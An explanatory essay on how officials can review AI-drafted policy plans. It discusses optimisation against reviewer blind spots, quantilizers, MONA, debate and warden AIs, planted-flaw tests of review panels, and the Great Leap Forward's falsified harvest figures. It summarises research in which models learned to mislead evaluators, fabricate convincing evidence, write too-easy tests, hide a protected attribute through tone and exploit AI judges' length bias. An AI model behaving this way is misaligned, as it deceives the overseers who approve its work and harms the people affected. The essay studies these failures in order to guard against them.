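Searching harder can produce a worse plan. In an invented example, the accurate reviewer from earlier has a blind spot, such as a statistic the reviewer always misreads, and one draft in 500 happens to hit it and gains ten points. These drafts are otherwise ordinary. Ten drafts will include one of them only 2% of the time. A thousand drafts will include at least one 86% of the time, and when they do, one of these will almost certainly win. The winner from a thousand drafts therefore has an average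 true value of about 0.6, compared with 1.1 for the winner from ten.

### Ways to search less, and what they cost

The table applies several rules for choosing a plan to the reviewer with the blind spot.

| Rule for choosing | Average true value | Chance that the plan exploits the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 drafts | 1.1 | 2% |
| Best of 1,000 drafts | 0.6 | 86% |
| First draft that scores above 2 | 1.3 | 2% |
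| First draft that scores above 5 | 0.2 | 91% |
| Random choice from the top tenth of 1,000 drafts | 1.2 | 2% |

The simplest remedy is to consider few candidates. But Armstrong points out that a thousand random worlds would be very unlikely to include either a marketing world or a good one. In his made-up example, one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, so an inspector should look at 10^101 or 10^102 of them, enough to find something acceptable and almost certainly nothing deceptive. Nobody knows the corresponding odds for hospital reforms. If the reviewer had no blind spot, stopping at ten drafts instead of a thousand would lose about half of the achievable value.

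Another remedy is satisficing, which means taking the first plan that is good enough. One of Armstrong's readers suggested it, and he agreed that it was better than his own idea of picking the best from a limited number of plans. A deceptive plan then wins only as often as it turns up among the plans that pass, instead of every time it appears. But the passing score has to be modest. With a passing score of 2, the reviewer in the table gets a decent plan after about twelve drafts. With a passing score of 5, hardly any honest draft passes, and nine times out of ten the first draft that does is one that hit the reviewer's blind spot. Kwa and colleagues note that their result about ever-higher passing scores could also describe an AI that picks at random among acceptable actions. A ministry that promises to accept any plan that saves at least 40,000 lives may think it is satisficing, but a passing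 score that high mostly selects badly overrated drafts.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, proposed a more formal version called a quantilizer. It takes the options that a trusted process would ordinarily produce, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motive with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash, because its goal doesn't cover crashes. Picking from the top tenth makes any option at most ten times as likely as it was under the trusted process, so the expected harm that the score leaves out can rise at most tenfold. If one ordinary reform in 500 hides a disaster, a quantilizer will choose a disaster at most one time in 50 when it picks from the top tenth, and at most one time in five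 when it picks from the top hundredth.

This guarantee has conditions. The post *when to use quantilization* explains that the original version assumes the score leaves out only harms. The people who set the score must also have remembered to count the mistakes they often make themselves. A critic adds that picking from the top tenth is about as strong a search as taking the best of ten, and the table supports this. A quantilizer still has a limit on hidden harm that is easy to state in advance, but the limit is relative to the risk in the drafts it picks from. If an AI that is already good at pleasing officials writes those drafts, ten times the ordinary risk may be very large.

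People can also draw up the options themselves. Armstrong suggests having them name 25 yes-or-no decisions that matter for the future. This gives about 33 million combinations, few enough that they are unlikely to include a marketing world. They are also much more likely to include something acceptable than 33 million random worlds would be. He requires that none of the options itself be a system that optimises for the inspectors' approval. The number of combinations doubles with each added decision, so letting an AI decide separately whether to close each of the country's 60 hospitals would give it more than a billion billion to search. Officials would limit the AI far more by writing six complete reforms and asking it to compare them, but they would miss any good reform they hadn't thought of.

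### Models trained on approval

All of these remedies limit the search while the AI is drafting, but training is also a search. Over many rounds, it reinforces whatever raters scored highly, so even an AI that writes only one draft may have been strongly selected to please them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well with a program that imitates human ratings. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write code, then asked people to judge the output. These evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly. On the passages, training with a reward built for the task raised approval by 6 percentage points while accuracy hardly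 improved, and evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. For programs, approval rose by 14 points, and evaluators accepted 48% of wrong ones, up from 30%.

The evaluators put in as much effort after training as before. They used their full three minutes on the passages and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. But the trained model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

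This experiment had serious flaws. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) that the program scoring the answers was not given the passage they were about, and that the model was given so little of it that about 86% of the questions were impossible to answer. They reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

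Their criticism greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training. The study still shows that a model may learn to sound right when its judge can't check the facts and the model can't find them out either. Developers would normally fix such a fault, but a ministry can't fix it when reading a thirty-year forecast based on one pilot district.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. In a shopping test, more than 80% of the trained model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. But all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more frequent. One was paltering, or misleading people with statements that are literally true. On political questions the increases were smaller, ranging from about 4% for paltering to nearly 10% for weasel words. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in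 Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a case in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become too flattering to be reliable.

MONA, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, limits what training can search for. It rewards each of the AI's steps separately, based on the step's immediate result and an overseer's forecast of the eventual outcome rather than the outcome itself. The AI therefore gains nothing by setting up a trick that succeeds only several steps later.

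The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but far too easy, so it scored well while its programs failed better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model scored lower in training but wrote better programs. In the second, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on them using the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. The model with ordinary training never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, while the MONA model did not. In the third, a simple grid game, an agent could block a camera to collect its reward twice, and only the agent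 with longer foresight learned to do so.

When the researchers instead based approval on how the loan task turned out after a fixed copy of the model finished it, the hidden signals returned. They also acknowledge that MONA may keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a MONA system would be unlikely to learn it. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they considered the systems too weak, and the stakes of their uses too low, to need it, but neither reason would apply to an AI that redesigns a country's hospitals.

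However, MONA wouldn't do much for someone who reads a finished plan. The method can't prevent flattering answers that are given in a single step, and a plan handed over all at once is also a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately, and a forty-hospital reform is clearly too large for that.

### Turner's case against aiming at approval

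Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks developers should not build AIs that aim at good evaluations. He considers designs in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them. If the actor's goal is a high score, it will look for any plan that gets one, including plans the grader scores too highly by mistake. For example, if the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor aims for high estimates rather than for diamonds.

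Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to learn what fools her. The first can still make mistakes, but he doesn't go looking for them. Turner also thinks it is wasteful to build a system in which the actor tries to trick the grader and the grader tries not to be tricked. He thinks there is about a 95% chance that developers will fail to make a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent actor. His argument counts against approval-directed agents, at least when their possible actions include something as rich as three paragraphs of English, and a plan is usually longer than that.

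Turner accepts some uses of scores. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a score without making a high score their goal. Turner also doesn't assume that training an AI with ratings makes high ratings its goal.

Rohin Shah, who helped develop MONA, replied that the alternative has the same weakness. If people use imperfect feedback to give an AI good values, it may learn slightly different ones. A child who was meant to value hard work might instead come to value difficulty, and sign up for harder and harder courses while his grades fall. If people reward an AI for a picture of diamonds because they think the diamonds are real, they teach it to value pictures. Shah added that considering only two or three plans does not by itself make an AI safe, because something must have selected those plans.

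Turner answered that values can be somewhat wrong without disaster, as they are in people who love their families imperfectly, whereas an AI that searches for its grader's errors needs to find only one. Shah thinks incorrect values can be just as dangerous in an AI that pursues them hard. Turner is more convincing about where the AI directs its effort, since an AI that looks for its grader's errors will find more than one that only comes across them by accident. But he hasn't shown that developers can reliably give an AI the right values, and his proposal depends on that. In the discussion that followed, someone on Turner's side conceded that it wasn't obvious which approach was more promising.

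An official can't tell from a document whether the AI that wrote it aims to help patients or to get it approved. Shah argues that a good grader would see all the reasoning behind a plan, not just the finished text. The ministry could ask for that reasoning and the rejected drafts, but both would come from the AI that wrote the plan.

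## Choosing, preparing and testing the reviewers

Some misleading plans will reach reviewers even if a ministry keeps search pressure low, so it matters how easily an AI can persuade its reviewers to accept them.

### How far AI text moves people

In written conversation, AI systems now persuade people better than experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI or a human persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further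 than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. The AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When the AI and the canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised over three times as much extra money.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their old conversations had shifted someone's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, with messages of about 55 words instead of 294, sent after a minute and a half instead of immediately.

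Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it makes more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when its speed and length were restricted. Across thirteen groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. Thirteen averages can't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion, and the researchers changed speed and length together. Still, an AI can make hundreds of claims in a written plan without being interrupted.

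An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that making AI models more persuasive can make them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27%, while tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model mattered less. Where these changes made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. An official who asks an AI for a more compelling draft may therefore get a less truthful one. Changing the instructions doesn't work on every model, though. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), instructions to persuade with information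 made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive.

The AI's persuasive advantage can also wear off. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers, and paid human persuaders for steering them to an assigned answer, right or wrong. People chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 59.9% of the time with a human persuader. When Claude argued for wrong answers, people got 55% right, compared with 70% for those who took the quiz alone. But Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about a point with each question. Another model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform the humans overall, although it was better at misleading people.

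The quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust an AI they had caught being wrong. Some stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and afterwards they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A reviewer of the clinic plan would not get this lesson in time, because the first promised benefit is ten years away.

All of these participants were volunteers, mostly discussing politics or trivia with a stranger. None was a professional judging a long plan in their own field, with a career and other people's lives at stake. Expertise might partly protect such a reviewer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 among those who knew less.

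The interviews by Felder and colleagues, in which half the developers admitted accepting plans they did not fully understand, are closer to real review. They suggest that reviewers often accept a plan without being persuaded by it, and measures against persuasion won't help if the reviewer isn't reading. Interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood their request without checking whether its proposal would work. One said that constant requests for confirmation had trained them to keep pressing Enter. The researchers later recorded 32 planning sessions, and seven developers' sessions ended without a question, correction or comment on the plan.

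### Choosing reviewers and setting their task

A ministry can't solve the problem by choosing sceptical reviewers, because the AI may persuade them too. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Of the participants who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various kinds of human persuader. The ministry would do better to choose reviewers for what they know and exclude anyone who stands to gain. For the clinic plan, the reviewers should include someone who has run a district hospital and someone who can find the weaknesses in a mortality forecast, and nobody whose promotion depends on the reform should review it.

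The simplest change to the task is to limit the plan's length. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so a limit on claims may work better than a page limit. The ministry could ask for the twenty claims on which the clinic plan most depends, each with its source, and let reviewers request more detail. This suggestion extrapolates from short chats in which the AI also had to slow down, whereas people reading a document already set their own pace. A tight limit also gives the AI an excuse to leave out an awkward fact, but reviewers can check all twenty claims, which they couldn't do with four hundred.

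Reviewers should also read the facts before the plan's vision. In the tool that Felder and colleagues built, the plan labels each assumption by its support: something the agent saw in the code, a statement from a named source, a guess that a later test will check, or an assertion with no support. Developers using it felt better able to judge a plan's assumptions. For the clinic plan, reviewers would first see the closures, the budget, the 3,000 deaths and the raw results from the pilot district. They would then write down how many lives they expect the reform to save before seeing the AI's figure of 40,000. That figure works out at 50 lives a year for each hospital closed, so a reviewer who had guessed five from the pilot data would know to ask why the AI's estimate is ten times higher. None of these studies tested the order of reading. The reason for recommending it is that people's estimates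 tend to drift towards a number they have just seen.

Each reviewer should then record a private judgement before the panel talks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people read two AIs arguing over an unfamiliar technology, answer a question about it alone, and then discuss it in small groups for up to ten minutes. 63.0% of the answers were right before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. When the researchers instead pooled private answers by a vote weighted by each person's confidence, 65.3% of the group decisions were right, though they calculated this by regrouping a partly different set of people. The accuracy of panels of AI judges fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the researchers forced them to agree. Discussion may still be useful for sharing facts that only one reviewer has, which these groups had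 little chance to do. If several reviewers doubted the plan before the discussion and all of them support it afterwards, the written record also lets somebody ask what they learned in between.

Waiting may help too. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Nobody knows how much of it would have faded after a week or a month. But a second private judgement a month later adds little delay to a plan that takes three years to carry out, and it would help show how much of the first was a passing impression.

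### Briefing reviewers on persuasion

Reviewers might resist persuasion better if they knew its usual methods. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analysed 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages and sorted their persuasion strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. The most closely linked strategies were conspiracy theories, appeals to fear and fabricated information.

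They then briefed some of 749 American adults on this playbook, using practice examples and a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. Everyone rated the believability of 20 claims on a seven-point scale, and the researchers measured the gap between each person's ratings of true and false claims. The briefing widened the average gap by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar subjects, with a margin of error that ran from almost zero to 0.80, and barely changed for familiar ones. The briefing left belief in true claims unchanged, whereas general warnings to be sceptical have sometimes made people doubt true and false claims alike.

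The reminder may be essential. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, the playbook without the reminder, it got worse at telling true claims from false ones because its judgments of the true ones became more skeptical. But people given the playbook without the reminder did not become more cynical.

An effect this small, on claims a sentence or two long, wouldn't justify relying much on a briefing. The playbook also fits AI plans badly, since a plan for hospital reform is unlikely to invoke a conspiracy. A ministry could write its own playbook from plans that have misled it, covering patterns such as a precise figure with a single source, or a long list of minor risks that leaves out the major one. It would take an hour, and most of the plan's subject matter would be unfamiliar to at least some of the panel.

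### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Private judgements are of little use if every reviewer has the same opinion. Many organisations therefore appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal, whatever they personally think of it. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on this practice found that people decided better when they received a devil's advocate's critique along with an expert's recommendation than when they received only the recommendation, which is how an AI's plan usually reaches its reviewer.

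The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that having someone play devil's advocate was enough. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a group member who sincerely held a minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas from the group than any of the advocates did. Perhaps people feel no need to question their own views when they know a critic is playing a role.

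Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic, and Nemeth compared one with a sincere critic, so both can be right. An appointed critic is probably better than none and worse than a colleague who actually disagrees. Neither result is about AI plans, and a panel that thinks of more ideas won't necessarily reject more bad proposals.

A dissenter who is right can still give in. Carro and colleagues put AI judges on panels of seven and gave some of them true background beliefs and others false ones. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed models from several companies and varied their assigned personalities, correct minorities gave in 11.1% of the time, mistaken ones corrected themselves 27.8% of the time, and discussion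 made the panels more accurate. AI judges are a poor guide to how civil servants behave, but people who trained together and have worked for years in one department may also share their mistakes.

The chair can use the private judgements to identify the real dissenters. The reviewer with the lowest opinion of the clinic plan can then speak first, before anyone senior praises it, and record an objection that the minister must answer in writing. If nobody has doubts, the chair can bring in an outsider who does, such as a doctor from one of the 40 hospitals, and appoint a devil's advocate only if that fails. Sincere dissenters also need protection from punishment. China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, lost his post after criticising the Great Leap Forward.

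### A second AI as adviser or opponent

Human critics tire and have other work, so a ministry might ask a second AI to help, either by advising the reviewer privately or by opposing the AI that wrote the plan.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI adviser could protect people from manipulation by another AI. In the study, 120 people made decisions in conversation with an AI, such as which candidate to hire or which business strategy to present to a board. In half of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal that went against the person's interests. Some participants also had a warden, a second AI that was weaker than the manipulator, read the conversation and privately warned them when it suspected manipulation. The manipulator achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. In simulations with AI systems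 in place of the people, even wardens no more capable than the AI they were protecting cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the first AI was honest, a warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision. In the hiring task, it tended to mistake ordinary discussion of a candidate's strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, these figures imply that a warden does more good than harm only when at least one adviser in five is manipulative. If following a manipulator is ten times as bad as rejecting honest advice, the threshold falls to one in forty. A warden is therefore better suited to a decision like the clinic plan, where a wrong approval could kill thousands of people, than to an office's routine plans.

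A warden looks for manipulation, but a plan can be badly wrong without containing any. An opponent looks for anything wrong with the plan. In experiments on AI debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers compare the results with those when a single AI argues for one answer, which is the correct one half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge statements about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single adviser. When the adviser argued against people who had started out right, only about half of them kept the right answer. Carro and colleagues found the same pattern on little-known technologies. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser produced no gain. (The starting figure is so low partly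 because the researchers made sure that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the subject.)

Someone who reads only the AI's own case for its plan is in the same position as the people in Rahman and colleagues' study who heard a single adviser. But that adviser was wrong half the time, which is unusually bad. People ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave them better off than a debate would. Debate therefore protects against an unreliable author, and a ministry should use it when it can't tell how reliable the author is, as with thirty-year forecasts.

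An opponent can also become manipulative. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind both to write solutions to mathematics problems that a weaker AI judge would accept and to attack those solutions as a critic. In early runs the critic won almost every time by writing longer and longer attacks, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer stopped this, although the researchers regret that it also kept the critic from making careful arguments. The ministry should therefore limit the opponent's claims as well as the author's.

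The judge should be a person for now. Debate helped human judges in both studies, but its effect on AI judges was mixed. In Carro and colleagues' study, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Taking the opponent from a different developer than the author would also be sensible, because the two would be less likely to share the same gaps. Debate cannot produce evidence that neither side has. The debaters in Rahman and colleagues' experiment could quote the relevant scientific papers, but two AIs arguing over the clinic plan would have evidence from only one pilot district.

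### Planting flaws to test a panel

A ministry can measure how good its panel is by giving it plans with known flaws. Medical journals have tested their reviewers this way. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five. Sara Schroter and colleagues later sent three altered papers to over 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each paper contained nine major errors, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of them on average. In another study, cited in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers did not notice that a fictitious paper's results failed to support its conclusions. The reviewers in these studies were experts working in their own field, and the papers they read were much shorter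 than a plan for national health reform.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training for peer reviewers, with 616 participants, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results differed between the trials. Checklists look more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with some training and an online checklist were better than the journals' usual process at noticing when a report of a clinical trial left out essential information. A checklist can remind a reviewer to ask how the AI chose the pilot district, but it is less likely to help with a flaw that its writers didn't anticipate.

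To build such a test, a ministry can copy the method of *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, which took five papers that a journal had published years earlier and put ten errors into each, chosen to cover topics the trainees were supposed to know. Officials could take old reform proposals they understand well and give each a single serious flaw. One version might rest on a pilot district with twice the usual number of nurses. Another might count deaths in clinics but not in ambulances on the way there. The set needs sound plans too, or a panel could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not which plans are tests, and the ministry must withdraw every test plan before anyone acts on it. Telling reviewers afterwards what they missed also gives them the experience that made Liu and colleagues' quiz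 takers more careful.

Suppose the tests show that a panel catches 60% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and that 5% of the plans it receives are bad. Out of 1,000 plans, 50 are bad and the panel approves 20 of them. It also approves 855 of the 950 good ones, so 20 of its 875 approvals, or 2.3%, are bad. The panel has roughly halved the risk, but it has rejected 95 good plans to stop 30 bad ones. The table shows how the result changes with the panel's skill and the quality of the plans it receives. The 29% catch rate is the share of individual errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found in the hardest of the three papers.

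| Share of bad plans caught | Bad plans among approvals, if 5% of submissions are bad | Bad plans among approvals, if 20% of submissions are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The share of approved plans that are bad depends as much on the quality of the incoming plans as on the panel's skill, and the planted-flaw test can measure only the panel's skill. A ministry that knows its panel catches 60% of bad plans still doesn't know whether 2% or 10% of the plans it approves are bad.

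Adding reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. If three people each have an independent 29% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one of them will notice it 64% of the time. With five people, this rises to 82%. Reviewers with the same training will do worse, because when one of them misses a flaw, the others will probably miss it too. Testing the whole panel together measures how often it actually notices flaws.

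A test needs many flawed plans to measure a panel's catch rate precisely. A panel that catches 36 of 60 flawed plans has a measured catch rate of 60%, but its real rate could easily be anywhere from about 47% to 72%. A panel that misses 5% of flawed plans on average would still catch all 60 about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score can't rule out a miss rate near 5%. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 flawed plans without a miss. At one day per plan, reviewing 60 takes twelve working weeks. Few ministries will do that for a panel that meets twice a year, but a standing panel could build up the record over several years by mixing one or two test plans into each month's work.

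### Why real plans are harder than planted ones

A panel is likely to do better on flaws that officials plant to test it than on flaws in real plans. Officials don't know which flaws the panel tends to miss, but an AI selected for winning approval may in effect have learned this, because the mistakes it still makes are the ones earlier reviewers overlooked.

Kenton and colleagues used the same AI judge throughout training, but as they trained the model to win its approval with no critic present, the judge became steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its approval kept rising after the solutions had begun to get worse. A test at the start of training would not have shown how accurate the judge was by the end. When training included a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%.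 Human judges may stay accurate for more or less time than this one, but Wen and colleagues' human evaluators also accepted more wrong answers from a model after it had trained on approval.

Repeated submission has a similar effect without any training. If a panel catches 60% of flawed plans and the AI can submit up to five versions of a flawed plan, at least one version will get through 92% of the time, assuming the panel judges each one afresh. The ministry should therefore count resubmissions and show the panel its previous objections.

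Evidence from journals weakly supports the same conclusion. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* reports that reviewers found only a fifth of the naturally occurring reporting deficiencies in a group of clinical trials, a smaller share than reviewers in the *BMJ* study found of the major planted errors. However, the two studies counted different kinds of fault, and the researchers who reported those trials weren't trying to hide anything from reviewers.

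A ministry can make its tests harder by using flaws that have already fooled people. It could have an AI write many flawed versions of an old plan, show them to a separate group of officials, and keep the versions that most of them approved. Testing the panel on these would be closer to having it review a real plan that the planning AI has optimised for approval, though probably still easier, because a ministry can't search for its panel's weaknesses as hard as a developer's training can. The ministry should also keep the panel's test results and the reasons for its decisions away from whoever trains the planning AI, because both would reveal what the panel overlooks.

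Even a perfect panel would miss some flaws when it only reads the plan. If the clinic plan misreports how many patients died in the pilot district, and the false number is consistent with the rest of the document, reviewers cannot detect the error by reading, so someone has to get the number from the district.

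## Checking a plan's facts through channels its author does not control

An independent channel is a source of facts about a plan that the plan's author neither supplies nor influences. China's leaders had almost none during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to overtake British industry and reach communism before the Soviet Union. The famine that followed killed roughly one in twenty Chinese, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. Poor review was partly to blame, because the leaders kept approving plans based on harvest figures from officials who had strong reasons to exaggerate.

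### How false harvests became policy

On 8 June 1958, officials of a commune in Henan province announced a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces the contest this set off. Claims for wheat reached 4,353 jin in Hubei ten days later and 8,585 in Qinghai in September. The claimed record for rice rose from 3,275 jin in Fujian on 12 July to 60,437 in Guangdong on 5 September. Corrected statistics for that year's harvest and farmland give a national average of about 210 jin per mu. Beijing had encouraged the contest. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) reports that from 1958 the central government gave most counties grain yield targets, all of which seem to have been unrealistically high.

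All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' table overstated their 1958 harvest. Jilin, which specialised in heavy industry and had less need to impress with its harvest, exaggerated by 13.4%. Shandong reported 50 million tonnes when it had harvested about 12 million, an exaggeration of 307.8%.

China's leaders knew that local officials were exaggerating. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that even allowing for this, the country had probably produced 425 million tonnes of grain, and at the very worst 375 million. The actual figure was about 200 million. Tan had discounted the reports, as a careful reviewer would, but without a second source he could only guess by how much.

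The government based its policy on the false figures. Mao worried about having too much grain and proposed planting less, and the area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The 1959 harvest was 15% smaller than the 1958 harvest, yet the state took at least 10% more grain from the villages. Its net grain exports that year were 4.16 million tonnes, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that ten million people died of the famine in 1960. That year the state exported another 2.66 million tonnes, and there were 16.5 million tonnes in the granaries.

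### A physicist's estimate

Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had returned from the United States in 1955, gave the high yields a scientific justification. In the more detailed of his calculations, which Wu Xiaobo (2009) sets out, the sunlight that falls on one mu in a year has enough energy to make 940,000 jin of carbohydrate. Qian assumed that plants could use at most a sixth of it and that half of what they grew would be grain, which left 78,000 jin. He took off a quarter for cloudy days and then a third for the cold season, and arrived at 39,000. In a shorter article, published about a week after the first wheat record, he promised more than twenty times the roughly 2,000 jin that communes were then claiming.

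Even if every step were right, this would be a physical limit on yield, not a prediction of what a farmer with ordinary seed, soil and fertiliser will harvest. The rice yield that Guangdong reported was 50% above that limit.

Mao seems to have taken the estimate seriously. Wu quotes him telling a small group in July 1959 that Qian's article and the stream of good news had naturally led him to think wild thoughts. Li Rui, his former secretary, was present and later wrote that Mao had believed Qian. Hua and Wang (2021), in *历史研究遭遇政治规矩* ("Historical research meets political rules"), restore a chapter on the affair that a Beijing publisher had cut from Iris Chang's biography of Qian. Some of Chang's interviewees blamed Qian for the famine. Chang thought this went too far, and could not establish whether he wrote from conviction, ambition or fear. The first false records came before his article,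 so he didn't start the contest. But his estimate looked like outside confirmation of the communes' reports, although it contained no measurements from any field.

### What Beijing knew

Several channels that might have exposed the truth no longer worked. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers printed the records, and local officials staged leaders' inspection tours of the countryside. The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever their provincial leaders wanted and keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them.

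During China's Great Famine, some people tried to report starvation and violence by letter. *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein, 2013) reviews a collection of party documents that includes six cases of officials intercepting letters to Mao and other leaders. One county secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold a hundred letters. The writer of one of them, a propaganda official who reported mass starvation, ended up doing hard labour. In one Sichuan county, some villagers walked to other counties to post their complaints. Investigators later found that ordinary people's letters about the violence there had been "fairly accurate".

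Foreigners could see that something was wrong. Time magazine noticed that the government was cutting city grain rations while boasting of a 375-million-tonne harvest. Jones and Poleman (1962) called the official figures "patently inflated" and put the 1960 harvest at about the 1957 level of 185 million tonnes. The corrected statistics imply about 145 million. The two analysts were independent of Chinese officials, but they had no access to the villages and missed much of the collapse.

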